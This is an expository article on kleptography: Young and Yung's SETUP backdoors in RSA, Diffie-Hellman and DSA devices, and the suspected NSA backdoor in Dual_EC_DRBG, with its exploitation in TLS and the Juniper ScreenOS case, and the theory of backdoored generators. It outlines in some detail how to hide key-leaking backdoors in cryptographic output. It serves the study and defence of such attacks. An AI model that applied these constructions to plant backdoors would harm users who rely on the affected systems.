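# Kleptography and the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor

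## Young and Yung's backdoors that only their maker can use

Kleptography is the study of cryptographic backdoors that only their maker can use. A device or program with such a backdoor follows its public specification and produces ordinary-looking output, but that output leaks the user's secrets to the maker. Other people can take the device apart and learn exactly how the backdoor works, yet still be unable to use it. Adam Young and Moti Yung founded the subject in 1996 and 1997. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that was a US standard from 2006 to 2014, is the best-known real design that fits their pattern.

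### Keys, exponents and random numbers

Public-key cryptography gives each user two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. Such systems depend on a trapdoor, a secret value that lets its holder easily do a computation that is infeasible for everyone else. In the RSA system, the owner multiplies two large primes, p and q, and publishes the product n (the modulus) together with an exponent e. A sender encrypts the number m as m^e mod n, the remainder when m^e is divided by n. The two primes are the trapdoor, because the owner can use them to compute the exponent that reverses the encryption. RSA's security rests on the assumption that nobody else can compute this exponent.

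Other systems rely on the difficulty of finding discrete logarithms. Given a large public prime p and a number g, a computer can calculate g^x mod p quickly, even when x has hundreds of digits, by repeated squaring (g^2, g^4, g^8 and so on). The exponent x is called the discrete logarithm, and cryptographers believe that recovering it from g and g^x is infeasible in well-chosen groups of numbers.

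Diffie and Hellman, in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), proposed a way for two people to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. Alice picks a secret exponent u and sends g^u, and Bob picks v and sends g^v. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret exponent, and both get g^(uv). The Diffie-Hellman assumption is that an eavesdropper who sees g^u and g^v has no feasible way to compute g^(uv).

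All these primes and exponents must be unpredictable. Devices often get them from a pseudorandom generator (PRG), an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that should look random. The generator keeps a secret state between outputs, and anyone who learns it can compute every later output until the generator takes in fresh randomness. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible computation can do more than negligibly better than guessing at telling them apart, and a PRG's output should be indistinguishable in this sense from truly random data. The definition covers only feasible computation because a computer with unlimited time could try every seed.

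### Simmons's subliminal channels

The idea of smuggling information out through innocent-looking cryptographic output is older than kleptography. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories came to it through arms control, where schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban had the host of the communication channel decrypt every message to check that it contained only the agreed data. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how the sender and receiver could pass hidden information despite this check. Suppose the sender has two secret encryption keys, and a message encrypted under either one decrypts to the same text under the host's key. The host sees only the expected text, but the receiver works out which key the sender used and so learns one extra bit. Simmons named this a subliminal channel.

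Digital signatures offered far more room for hidden messages. In ElGamal's signature scheme, the signer picks a fresh random number for each signature. Simmons replaced that number with a message. The signature still passes every check, and a receiver who knows the signer's private key can solve the signing equation for the message. But that receiver can also forge the signer's signature, a shortcoming Simmons (1994) returned to in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*. Simmons's sender also hides the message knowingly, whereas Young and Yung had the device do the hiding without its owner's knowledge.

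### What a sealed chip could leak

Young and Yung's work was prompted by Capstone, a US government chip. According to the April 1993 fact sheet *CAPSTONE CHIP TECHNOLOGY*, the National Security Agency (NSA) had developed Capstone to combine encryption, the proposed Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a key exchange and a random number generator on one chip. It would also have key escrow, which lets authorised officials recover users' keys. EPIC, a privacy organisation, noted that the NSA had classified the encryption algorithm. Buyers therefore had to trust hardware they could not inspect. The escrow was public knowledge, but in 1996 Young and Yung asked what else such a chip might leak while its outputs looked normal.

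The most obvious backdoors can be used by people other than their maker. Suppose every chip uses the same prime p in its RSA keys. The maker can divide any customer's modulus by p to get the other prime, but two customers can also find p, without opening a chip, by computing the greatest common divisor of their moduli. A fixed secret seed in the chip's random number generator is harder to notice from outside, and the maker can rerun the generator to get every key. As Yung notes in *Kleptography*, a set of lecture slides, a reverse-engineer who reads out the seed can do the same, which makes the backdoor available to any rival with a good laboratory.

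Young and Yung had met this problem around 1995 in malicious software. They recall in *Cryptovirology*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that an early extortion program, the AIDS Trojan, scrambled the names of its victims' files but carried the key for unscrambling them in its own code, where an analyst could find it. They saw that the attacker should put only a public key in the program, so that an analyst who examined the code wouldn't find the private key. The same method solves the problem for the backdoored chip, which encrypts one of its owner's secrets with the maker's public key and hides the result in its normal output. Young and Yung call such a mechanism a SETUP, for Secretly Embedded Trapdoor with Universal Protection.

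### The conditions of a SETUP

Young and Yung, in *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (1997), give the definition as a comparison between an honest cryptosystem C, with a public specification, and an altered version C'. The alteration is a regular SETUP under these conditions:

1. C' accepts the inputs that the specification of C describes.
2. C' runs efficiently and contains the attacker's public encryption function.
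3. The attacker's private decryption function is nowhere in C'. Only the attacker has it.
4. The outputs of C' conform to the specification, and they also contain bits of the user's secret key that the attacker can easily extract.
5. Nobody except the attacker can feasibly tell the outputs of C' from the outputs of C.
6. People who discover the backdoor and learn its details still cannot determine past or future keys.

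The definition treats concealment and exclusivity as separate properties. Someone who opens the chip will see that it runs a different algorithm, so the backdoor is no longer concealed, but still only the attacker can recover the stolen keys.

In 1997 Young and Yung also distinguished three strengths of SETUP. Outsiders cannot detect a weak SETUP, but the device's owner, who knows their own private key, can detect it from the outputs. The owner cannot detect a regular SETUP either, unless they can see inside the device. With a strong SETUP, even users who fully reverse-engineer the device between uses cannot steal any key. If the device applies the backdoor only some of the time, they also cannot tell the compromised keys from the sound ones.

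### Hiding a prime in an RSA key

An RSA modulus has room to spare: a key generator can fix half of its bits in advance and still find two primes to match. The 1996 attack put a ciphertext there. The chip contains the attacker's own RSA modulus, half as long as the victim's. For a 2048-bit victim key, the attack in outline runs like this:

- The chip picks a 1024-bit prime p and encrypts it with the attacker's public key, which gives a 1024-bit ciphertext.
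- It appends 1024 random bits to the ciphertext and treats the whole as one long number.
- It divides the long number by p and takes the quotient as q. If q is not prime, it starts again.
- It publishes n = pq as the owner's modulus.

Multiplying p by q gives the long number minus the remainder of the division. That remainder is smaller than p, so subtracting it changes the lower half of the number and at most borrows 1 from the upper half. The upper half of n, which is part of the public key, is therefore either the ciphertext or one less than it. The chip never has to send the attacker anything, because the attacker can look up the public key, decrypt both possible ciphertexts and check whether either result divides n.

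An owner who knew the design could detect this version by encrypting p, which is part of the private key, with the attacker's public key, just as the chip did. If the result matches the upper half of n, the chip has the backdoor. The 1997 version prevented this check with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In a simplified form shown in Yung's slides, the chip picks a random value s, computes p as a one-way hash of s, and encrypts s instead of p. The attacker decrypts s and hashes it to get p. The owner has p but cannot recover s from it, so the owner cannot repeat the encryption to check for a match.

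The ciphertexts also left a statistical trace. They are always smaller than the attacker's modulus, so the upper halves of infected keys would never fall in the range above it. Young and Yung remove this trace with a step they call probabilistic bias removal. Suppose the ciphertexts run from 0 to 5 but should run from 0 to 7. If the ciphertext is 0 or 1, the chip tosses a coin to decide whether to keep it or replace it with 7 or 6 respectively. If it is between 2 and 5, the chip keeps it on heads and starts over on tails. All eight values are then equally likely, and the attacker can still undo the replacement.

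The RSA attack took years to get right. In *Malicious Cryptography* (2005), Young and Yung acknowledge that the 1996 version drew its primes from a skewed distribution, as Crépeau and Slakmon had also noted, so the claim that it was indistinguishable from honest key generation was weaker than it had seemed. For a corrected version, they sketch a proof that an outsider who could recover the stolen primes could also factor either the attacker's modulus or the victim's. The proof treats the hash as a random oracle, an idealised function with random outputs. The attacker's key is also shorter than the victim's, so in the example above, anyone who factors a single 1024-bit number can recover every infected 2048-bit key. Later versions that Yung describes use elliptic curves for the hidden encryption because they give shorter ciphertexts at comparable security.

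### The discrete-log kleptogram

A Diffie-Hellman exchange has no large block of bits that the device can set as it likes, because the device sends only a single number, g raised to a secret power. In 1997, Young and Yung instead built a channel out of two runs of the protocol. They call the result a kleptogram, which is data encrypted for the attacker and hidden inside the normal output of a cryptographic device.

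What follows is a simplified form. The attacker has a private key X and puts the public key Y = g^X in the device.

1. On first use the device picks c1 at random, sends m1 = g^c1, and keeps c1 in its memory.
2. On second use it does not pick a random exponent. It computes Y^c1, hashes the result to get c2, and sends m2 = g^c2.
3. The attacker, listening on the line, computes m1^X. This equals g^(c1·X), which is Y^c1, so the attacker can hash it and get c2.

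For example, let p = 23, g = 5 and X = 6, so that Y = 5^6 mod 23 = 8. If the device picks c1 = 15, it sends m1 = 5^15 mod 23 = 19 and privately computes 8^15 mod 23 = 2. The attacker computes 19^6 mod 23 and also gets 2.

The attacker raises Bob's second message to the power c2 to get the key to the second conversation. In effect, the device has run a third Diffie-Hellman exchange, with the attacker, inside its two exchanges with Bob. The attacker's half was built into the device at the factory. The device can also continue the chain, deriving c3 from Y^c2 and so on, so that only the first conversation stays private. Yung points to the same chain in Dual_EC_DRBG.

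The published version adds two fixed constants a and b, a fixed odd number W, a coin toss t that is 0 or 1, and a pseudorandom function H with a secret seed in place of the plain hash. On second use the device computes

z = g^(c1 − W·t) · Y^(−a·c1 − b) mod p

and sets c2 = H(z). The attacker computes r = m1^a · g^b and then z1 = m1 / r^X, which equals z if the coin gave 0. The test is whether g^H(z1) equals m2. If it does not, the attacker divides z1 by g^W and tries again.

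These additions are meant to prevent detection. In the simplified form, anyone who knows Y can tell from m1 whether Y^c1 is a perfect square modulo p. Because W is odd, the coin toss makes it unpredictable whether z is a perfect square. The constants a and b and the seed of H matter most where users can see the secret exponents, as the signer can in ElGamal's signature scheme. In the 1996 attack on that scheme, the device computed each new exponent directly from Y and the previous exponent. A signer can use the signing key to recover the exponents, then calculate Y from any two consecutive ones. Every pair gives the same number, which reveals the backdoor even to a signer who didn't already know Y. That attack was a weak SETUP, and the published kleptogram turns it into a regular one.

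The SETUP for ElGamal signatures is not strong, since a signer who extracts the seed and the constants can repeat the device's computation and see that it matches. Young and Yung left a strong version as an open problem. ElGamal encryption does have a strong SETUP, because nobody knows an efficient way to recover the exponent from a ciphertext, even with the private key. Young and Yung also adapted the kleptogram to elliptic curves, where the group consists of points on a curve and multiplying a point by a number replaces exponentiation.

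The kleptogram's claims of exclusivity and concealment rest on different assumptions. Exclusivity follows from the Diffie-Hellman assumption, because an outsider with the full design still has to compute g^(c1·X) from g^c1 and g^X. However, the device has to store c1 until the next use, and someone who opens it before then can compute c2. Chaining makes this worse, since a captured exponent yields all the later ones in the chain. Concealment depends on H, whose values must look random to everyone without the seed. A signer who extracts the seed from the device can detect the backdoor, but one who sees only the outputs cannot, even after recovering every exponent from them.

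### A private key in two signatures

Young and Yung measure a backdoor by its leakage bandwidth. An (m, n)-leakage scheme gives the attacker m secrets over n outputs, so the basic kleptogram is a (1, 2) scheme. In a Diffie-Hellman device, this lets the attacker decrypt one conversation out of two. The leak is much more serious in DSA, because the attacker can compute the owner's permanent signing key from a single secret exponent.

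A DSA signer has a private key x and a public key y = g^x mod p. To sign a message whose hash is h, the signer picks a fresh random k and computes r = (g^k mod p) mod q, where q is a 160-bit prime, and s = (h + x·r)/k mod q. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone who learns k can solve the second equation for x.

To use the kleptogram, the attacker needs all of g^k mod p, where p is a prime of at least 512 bits, but the signature contains only r, the remainder of that number modulo q. The attacker can recover the full number because the standard procedure for verifying a signature computes g^(h/s) · y^(r/s) mod p, which equals g^k mod p. So the attacker verifies the first signature, uses g^k mod p to derive the k of the second signature, and solves for x.

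Once the attacker knows the private key x, they can also solve for the k used in the first signature. This k need not be random, and Young and Yung showed how to hide a 160-bit message in it, behind a mask that depends on x. Two signatures then leak the 160-bit private key and 160 bits of chosen text, an average of 80 bits of each per signature. Young and Yung compared this with about 14 chosen bits per signature in Simmons's channel.

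The comparison makes Young and Yung's result look slightly better than it is. Simmons had described a broadband channel in DSA that uses every bit of the signature not needed for its security, but the receiver must already know the signer's private key. His narrowband channels don't require the key but carry far less, and the 14-bit figure makes sense only for them. Young and Yung's real advance was to get the private key to a receiver who starts without it, who can then use the broadband channel as well.

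### Countermeasures and what they cost an attacker

One remedy for RSA is to have the key generator derive half of the modulus's bits pseudorandomly from a seed, which leaves no room for the hidden ciphertext. In 2005 Young and Yung reported that this defeats their own earlier RSA backdoors and Crépeau and Slakmon's, though industry standards did not yet account for such attacks. The remedy works only if somebody can check the seed, since a dishonest chip could otherwise ignore the rule.

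The DSA attack requires the maker to know which p, q and g the customer will use. If customers later choose their own parameters, the SETUP fails. The maker can still leak their keys by storing its private key X in the chip, but the backdoor is then no longer exclusive, because anyone who opens the chip also gets X.

Inspecting source code exposes the backdoor and prevents further theft, but it does not undo earlier thefts. Young and Yung call inspection imperative for programs that use ElGamal to send the key of a faster cipher, since one ciphertext from an infected program can be enough to expose that key. However, they do not expect people to inspect code very carefully. In their 2005 paper, they note that Nguyen had found an error in an open-source signature program so serious that one signature revealed the key.

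Testing a sealed device from outside is the easiest defense for an attacker to evade. Yung points out that a backdoor can stay inactive until the device has been in service for a while, or run once in a thousand uses, and the attacker loses only some bandwidth. Young and Yung conclude that tamper resistance is no reason to trust a device, and that users have to trust its manufacturer instead. An attacker would then have to be the manufacturer, corrupt it, or tamper with the specification it builds from. Later defensive work starts from the specification. *Cliptography* (2017), a conference tutorial, covers ways to redesign specifications to limit kleptographic attacks without changing the underlying algorithms.

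## How Dual_EC_DRBG works and how far it fits the definition

The suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is in the specification itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the generator in June 2006 in the standard SP 800-90, alongside three others that use hash functions and ciphers. The standard did not name Dual EC's designer. NIST's John Kelsey confirmed in December 2013, in the slides *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that the design and its constants came from the NSA.

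### One step of the generator

Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, where sP means the point P added to itself s times. Recovering s from P and sP is a discrete logarithm problem. On the curve called P-256, each point is a pair (x, y) of 256-bit numbers that satisfies the curve's equation. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. P is the curve's usual starting point, and the standard gives no origin for Q. The state s is a secret 32-byte number. One step goes like this:

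1. The generator computes sP and takes its x-coordinate, x(sP), as the new state s.
2. It computes x(sQ) with the new s, drops the top 2 bytes and outputs the other 30.

An outsider who sees the output would have to solve a discrete logarithm to recover s. The number of points on the curve is prime, so, as Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* explains, there is always a number d such that P = dQ. Someone who knows d, however, can multiply sQ by it to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so the attacker can find that state without learning the current s.

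The attacker can recover the two dropped bytes with little work. They have 2^16 possible values, and about half of these give an x-coordinate that belongs to no point on the curve. Each of the others belongs to two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), which lead to the same next state, so about 2^15 candidates remain. The attacker multiplies each by d to get a possible state, computes the output that would follow, and compares it with the generator's actual next output. A match identifies the generator's state, which the attacker can use to compute later outputs.

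Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, announced this attack at the Crypto conference in August 2007. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, report a test in which they replaced Q with a point of their own. In every run, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

A small example uses powers modulo 23 instead of curve points and drops no bytes. Let Q = 2 and d = 7, so that P = 2^7 mod 23 = 13, and let the starting state be 3. The new state is 13^3 mod 23 = 12, and the output is 2^12 mod 23 = 2. The attacker sees the 2 and computes 2^7 mod 23 = 13. This is the next state, which the generator itself reaches as 13^12 mod 23. The attacker then correctly predicts the next output, 2^13 mod 23 = 4. (The first output happens to equal Q here. A starting state of 9 avoids the coincidence: the new state is 3, the output is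 8, and the attacker computes 8^7 mod 23 = 12, the next state.)

This is the same algebra as in Young and Yung's discrete-log kleptogram. Q corresponds to g, P to the attacker's public key Y, and d to the private key X.

### Attacks on real software

An attacker needs to see nearly a whole block of output, and it was unclear whether real systems would reveal that much. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) tested this on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. When a TLS connection opens, the server sends some random bytes unencrypted and uses others to make its secret key. If both come from Dual EC, the attacker may be able to compute the secret bytes from the public ones.

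The researchers did not know d for the standard points, so they picked a secret number e, computed a new Q as eP, and inverted e to get the matching d. They then put their Q into four TLS libraries, recorded connections and broke them on a 16-processor cluster.

| Library and case | Consecutive output bytes exposed | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA Security's BSAFE for C | 31–60 | about 2 seconds |
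| BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft's SChannel, using earlier connections | 28 | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, using a single connection | 30 on average | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process ID and counter known | 32 | about 1 second |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process ID unknown, counter known | 32 | 83 minutes |

When a server reveals 28 bytes instead of 30, the attacker has to guess 16 more bits, which raises the number of candidates from about 2^15 to 2^31. Searching them still took only about an hour. If the server signed with DSA or its elliptic-curve version, breaking one connection also revealed the random number used in a signature, from which the attacker could compute the server's long-term signing key, as in Young and Yung's DSA attack.

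The attack did not work on OpenSSL as shipped, because Dual EC did not run there. A faulty self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started, a bug that went unnoticed during government certification. The researchers fixed the bug in case some vendor had quietly done the same. OpenSSL also mixes the time, a counter and the process ID into the state before each request. The attacker has to guess any unknown part of these values, and each unknown bit of the counter doubles the 83-minute attack time.

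Extra input was a more serious obstacle to the attacker in the 2006 version of the standard. The generator mixed the input into the old state before multiplying by P, so an attacker who had seen only one block could not use sP to find the next state. In March 2007 NIST added another state update at the end of each request, which lets the attacker compute the updated state first and then guess the input. The official reason for the change was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) object in *Dual EC* that mixing in the input before the update would have done this more simply and efficiently, without restoring the backdoor. However, none of the attacks in the table depended on the change.

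### Dual EC against the SETUP conditions

Young and Yung's definition compares an honest system with an altered one. For Dual EC, the natural honest version is the same generator with a Q chosen by someone who didn't know which multiple of P it was. In the altered version, the designer computed Q as a multiple of P and kept the multiplier secret. The results for the six conditions are as follows.

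1. The altered version accepts the specified inputs, since the two versions run the same code.
2. It is as efficient as the honest version and contains the attacker's public key, in the form of P and Q. Both versions are slow: Checkoway and colleagues put Dual EC at about a hundred times slower than the other generators in the standard, even with every known optimisation.
3. The private key d is nowhere in the device.
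4. The outputs conform to the specification, and the attacker can easily extract the state from them. The user's later keys follow from the state. This fails if the software reveals too little output or keeps mixing in input that the attacker cannot guess.
5. Outsiders cannot tell the two versions apart. If the designer multiplies P by a random secret number, every possible Q is equally likely, just as it is with a blind choice.
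6. People who learn exactly how the backdoor works still cannot use it without d, and to compute d they would have to solve a discrete logarithm.

Dual EC does better on the fifth condition than Young and Yung's own designs, which anyone who opens the chip can detect. Someone who opens a Dual EC device finds only P and Q, and neither these constants nor the outputs show whether anyone knows d. Finding d with unlimited computing power would not settle the question, because a d exists for every Q, including one generated without a backdoor.

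A designer can, however, prove that they don't know d by deriving Q from a published seed with a hash function, because nobody could steer the result towards a point whose d they knew. Kelsey (2015) notes in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that NIST's standard includes such a procedure and that apparently nobody ever used it.

### Where the fit fails

A device with Dual EC contains the backdoor because it follows its specification, whereas Young and Yung's corrupt device departs from a sound one. Young and Yung recommended inspecting the source code, but with Dual EC this reveals only what NIST published. The maker of the backdoor doesn't need to corrupt any manufacturer, because each one that implements the standard installs the same constants. NIST counted more than 50 certified products or components that included Dual EC, but it did not know how many customers used it.

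Anyone who asked where Q came from could also see that a backdoor was possible. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom described it in a patent application in January 2005 and proposed using it for key escrow. Bernstein and colleagues cite Kelsey's recollection that Ferguson reported it to a standards committee the same year. After the 2007 announcement, Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, told readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. The NSA's insistence on it puzzled him because, as a trapdoor, it was "public, and rather obvious". A SETUP can survive such publicity in the sense that d stays secret, but users who hear the warning can switch to another generator. Many did not, and Dual EC was still the default in RSA Security's BSAFE in 2013.

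The third difference is that Dual EC's outputs are measurably biased. Kristian Gjøsteen showed this in March 2006, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack in May, before NIST published the standard. The honest version has the same bias, so the bias doesn't help anyone detect whether someone kept d. But it makes Dual EC fail the basic test for a pseudorandom generator, which gives users a reason to look more closely. A good kleptographic design should avoid giving them one.

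The bias and the backdoor both exist because the generator drops too few bits. Each 30-byte output has 2^16 possible completions, and the number that lie on the curve varies slightly between outputs, so some outputs are more likely than others. Shumow and Ferguson suggested dropping half of the 256 bits, which would have fixed the bias and left the attacker with 2^128 completions, too many to try.

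### The evidence that someone kept d

A published d would prove the case at once, since anyone could check that dQ equals P. Nobody has published one, and the evidence against the NSA comes from documents.

In October 2004, Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that July, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". He wrote that Q could have been generated openly, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it in public. If Johnson was right, somebody once had a number e with Q = eP, from which d is easy to compute, but the email does not show that they kept e.

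Kelsey later reported that the NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification. The NSA also said it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST allowed alternative points, but advised against them and certified only products that used the NSA's.

In 2014 NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology had outside experts review what had gone wrong, and published their separate assessments in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*. Steven Lipner of Microsoft thought the NSA's statement might be literally true, but saw no clear justification for the secrecy when secure public methods existed. The cryptographer Bart Preneel called the argument about existing devices very weak, because two devices can communicate without using the same random number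 generator. NIST could have accepted new points without affecting products already in use.

When Schneier warned about Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007, NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. This was a poor reason, since the algorithm itself could never have provided such evidence. NIST also had Johnson's email by then. Its staff told the 2014 reviewers that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

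In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on classified documents, leaked by Edward Snowden, describing an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. According to the Times, the memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 standard, which two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007. The article did not name Dual EC, but the description fits it. Within days, NIST told users to stop using the generator. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said the choice had let the company meet government certification requirements. NIST dropped Dual EC from the draft of its revised standard in April 2014.

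In May 2014, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, offered the innocent explanation that the agency wanted to use Dual EC itself and expected nobody else to bother with something so slow. He also said that no one had met his challenge to generate their own parameters and show that the attack worked in practice, though Checkoway and colleagues had posted their results the month before. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the NSA has never publicly explained its instruction to Johnson or the payment to RSA.

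There is also circumstantial evidence. In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal for a TLS extension called Extended Random, which makes each side send more random bytes. Against servers that otherwise send 28 random bytes, this would cut the attack from 2^31 candidates back to 2^15. The stated reason was that 28 bytes were too few for high-security use, although Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that comes close to exploiting this. The cryptographer Matthew Green cautions in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that evidence of a cryptographic backdoor is never absolute proof, so investigators have to look for patterns of unlikely coincidences.

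Among the 2014 reviewers, Edward Felten of Princeton found it "highly likely" that Dual EC contained a trapdoor created by the NSA, while Lipner saw no clear signs in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm. Felten's conclusion seems stronger. The NSA could have removed all suspicion with almost no effort by deriving Q openly, and by Johnson's account it refused to do so nearly two years before the standard came out.

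### Intruders replace Q at Juniper

The best evidence of what someone other than the designer can do with such a backdoor comes from the case of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* reconstructs the case from dozens of versions of ScreenOS, the software in Juniper's NetScreen devices. Organisations use these devices to run encrypted private networks (VPNs).

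Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS in 2008, using its own Q, whose origin it has never explained. It meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack. But the two routines shared a loop counter, and the first routine set it to its final value, so the second generator never ran and the devices used raw Dual EC output. In the same release, Juniper lengthened the random values that the devices send unencrypted. They went from 20 bytes to 32, and the attack needs at least 26.

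In 2012 unknown intruders got into Juniper's source code, replaced Q with another point, and changed the expected answer in a self-test to match. Juniper shipped the intruders' Q to customers until December 2015, when it announced that it had found unauthorised code. To confirm the danger, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted VPN connections using only each connection's recorded traffic.

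The NSA uses the term NOBUS, "nobody but us", for a capability that only it can use. A SETUP keeps a backdoor exclusive against people who can only read the device, but not against people who can change it, because whoever replaces the public key takes over the backdoor. The outputs under the new Q were computationally indistinguishable from those under the old one, so no test of the outputs by Juniper or its customers could have revealed the switch. Putting a backdoor into a sound generator would usually take much larger changes, which a reviewer would be more likely to spot.

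Felten had warned in 2014 that a vendor or a malicious insider could substitute their own points. He called the suspected NSA trapdoors "impure" because they also made users less secure against other attackers. Juniper's first patch restored its original Q, which shut out the intruders but gave access back to anyone who knew the original d. Juniper agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

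## The theory of backdoored random number generators

Dual EC's outputs are slightly biased, so even someone without the trapdoor can distinguish them from random bits, which a secure pseudorandom generator (PRG) must prevent. This left open whether a designer could build a generator that only the designer can break and that is provably secure against everyone else.

In 1983, Umesh and Vijay Vazirani showed that the Blum-Blum-Shub generator has a trapdoor. The generator repeatedly squares a number modulo n = pq and outputs the last bit of each result. Someone who knows p and q can take square roots and run it backwards. The Vaziranis used this trapdoor as a tool in designing protocols. In 2015, *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, by Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, adapted the idea to the case of a malicious designer.

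### What counts as a backdoored generator

In their definition, a backdoored PRG consists of three algorithms (K, G, A):

- K creates the parameters. It produces a public key pk, which everyone sees, and a secret key sk, which is the trapdoor.
- G is the generator. It takes pk and the current state, and computes an output and the next state.
- A is the designer's attack. It takes sk and some outputs, and breaks the generator.

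The generator has to be secure in the usual sense against everyone without sk. It is (t, q, δ)-secure if no algorithm that is given pk and runs for time t can tell q outputs from random bits with an advantage above δ. The advantage ranges from 0, when the algorithm does no better than guessing, to 1, when it is always right.

The designer can win in three ways:

- Distinguishing: A tells a series of outputs from random bits.
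- State recovery: A computes the current state from the outputs so far, which gives the designer all later outputs.
- Random seek: A takes any one output and computes any other, earlier or later.

In Dual EC, the designer recovers the state in about 2^16 steps. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko's attack, which doesn't need the trapdoor, takes about as long and distinguishes a single output from random bits with an advantage δ of about 1/100, far too large for a sound generator. Dropping half the bits, as Shumow and Ferguson suggested, would reduce δ but also prevent the designer from recovering the state.

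### Why a backdoored generator is public-key encryption

Dodis and colleagues showed that the designer doesn't need to drop any bits. In their simplified version of Dual EC, the designer picks a secret x and publishes X = g^x. From the state s, the generator outputs g^s and takes X^s as its next state. As in the kleptogram, the designer raises the output to the secret power x to get X^s. Under a slightly stronger form of the Diffie-Hellman assumption, g^s and X^s look like unrelated random group elements to everyone else. Curve points in their usual encoding don't look like random bits, but encodings such as Elligator make them look random.

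The same trick works with any key encapsulation mechanism (KEM), a public-key method for sharing a fresh random key. The sender uses the public key to produce the random key and a ciphertext, and the receiver uses the secret key to recover the random key from the ciphertext. Dodis and colleagues used KEMs to prove that backdoored PRGs exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose ciphertexts look like random bits.

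To get a backdoored generator from such encryption:

1. Make a KEM by picking a random key and encrypting it. The ciphertext looks random even to someone who knows the key, so the two together look like a pair of unrelated random strings.
2. Let the generator's state supply the randomness for the KEM, stretched with an ordinary PRG if necessary. Output the ciphertext and keep the key as the next state.
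3. The designer decrypts an output and has the next state.
4. To see that nobody else can break the generator, replace its outputs with random strings one at a time. The initial state is random, so swapping the first ciphertext and key for random strings changes any test's advantage by at most the KEM's own δ. The second state is now random too, and the same argument applies to the second output. After q swaps everything is random, so the total advantage is at most qδ.

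To get encryption from a backdoored generator:

1. The receiver runs K, publishes pk and keeps sk.
2. To send a 1, the sender starts the generator from a fresh random state and sends q outputs. To send a 0, the sender sends random bits of the same length.
3. The receiver runs A. If A has advantage ε, the receiver reads the bit correctly with probability at least 1/2 + ε/2.
4. An eavesdropper doesn't have sk and guesses the bit with probability at most 1/2 + δ/2.
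5. When δ is negligible and ε is not, the sender can repeat the process and combine the results with a known amplification method, until the receiver almost never makes a mistake and the eavesdropper still learns almost nothing.

Most generators use only symmetric primitives, such as hash functions and block ciphers, and cryptographers don't know how to build public-key encryption from these alone. By the theorem, anyone who put an exclusive backdoor into a purely symmetric generator would have found such a construction. Dodis and colleagues suggest that this explains why nobody has reported such a backdoor in real use. Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues likewise conclude in *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (2016) that symmetric generators are less likely to have backdoors.

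This is a good reason to prefer symmetric generators, but it doesn't prove that they have no backdoors. An agency could have made the discovery and kept it secret. A designer who doesn't need exclusive access can plant an ordinary weakness, which takes no public-key encryption, and hope that nobody else finds it. The theorem also covers only the design, not the code. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) reports that Debian's open-source generator was broken for two years because someone had mistakenly removed a line that helped to seed it. As a remedy, the paper gives a machine-checked proof that covers both the design and the program of one widely used hash-based generator.

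### The Micali-Schnorr generator

A generator can also contain public-key operations and a secret its author knew, without anyone knowing how to exploit them. ISO 18031 standardizes one such generator, based on a design by Silvio Micali and Claus Schnorr. In *On the Possibility of a Backdoor in the Micali-Schnorr Generator* (2023), Davis, Green and colleagues tried to find a backdoor in it.

The generator has an RSA modulus N and an exponent e. At each step it computes s^e mod N from the state s, keeps the top bits as the next state and outputs the rest. With a 1024-bit modulus it can output 864 bits and keep 160. The standard recommends particular moduli, and correspondence released under the Freedom of Information Act indicates that the NSA wrote the generator and chose these moduli. The standard describes them as products of primes that its author picked, so the author must have had the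 factors, whereas the NSA could have produced Dual EC's points without learning d.

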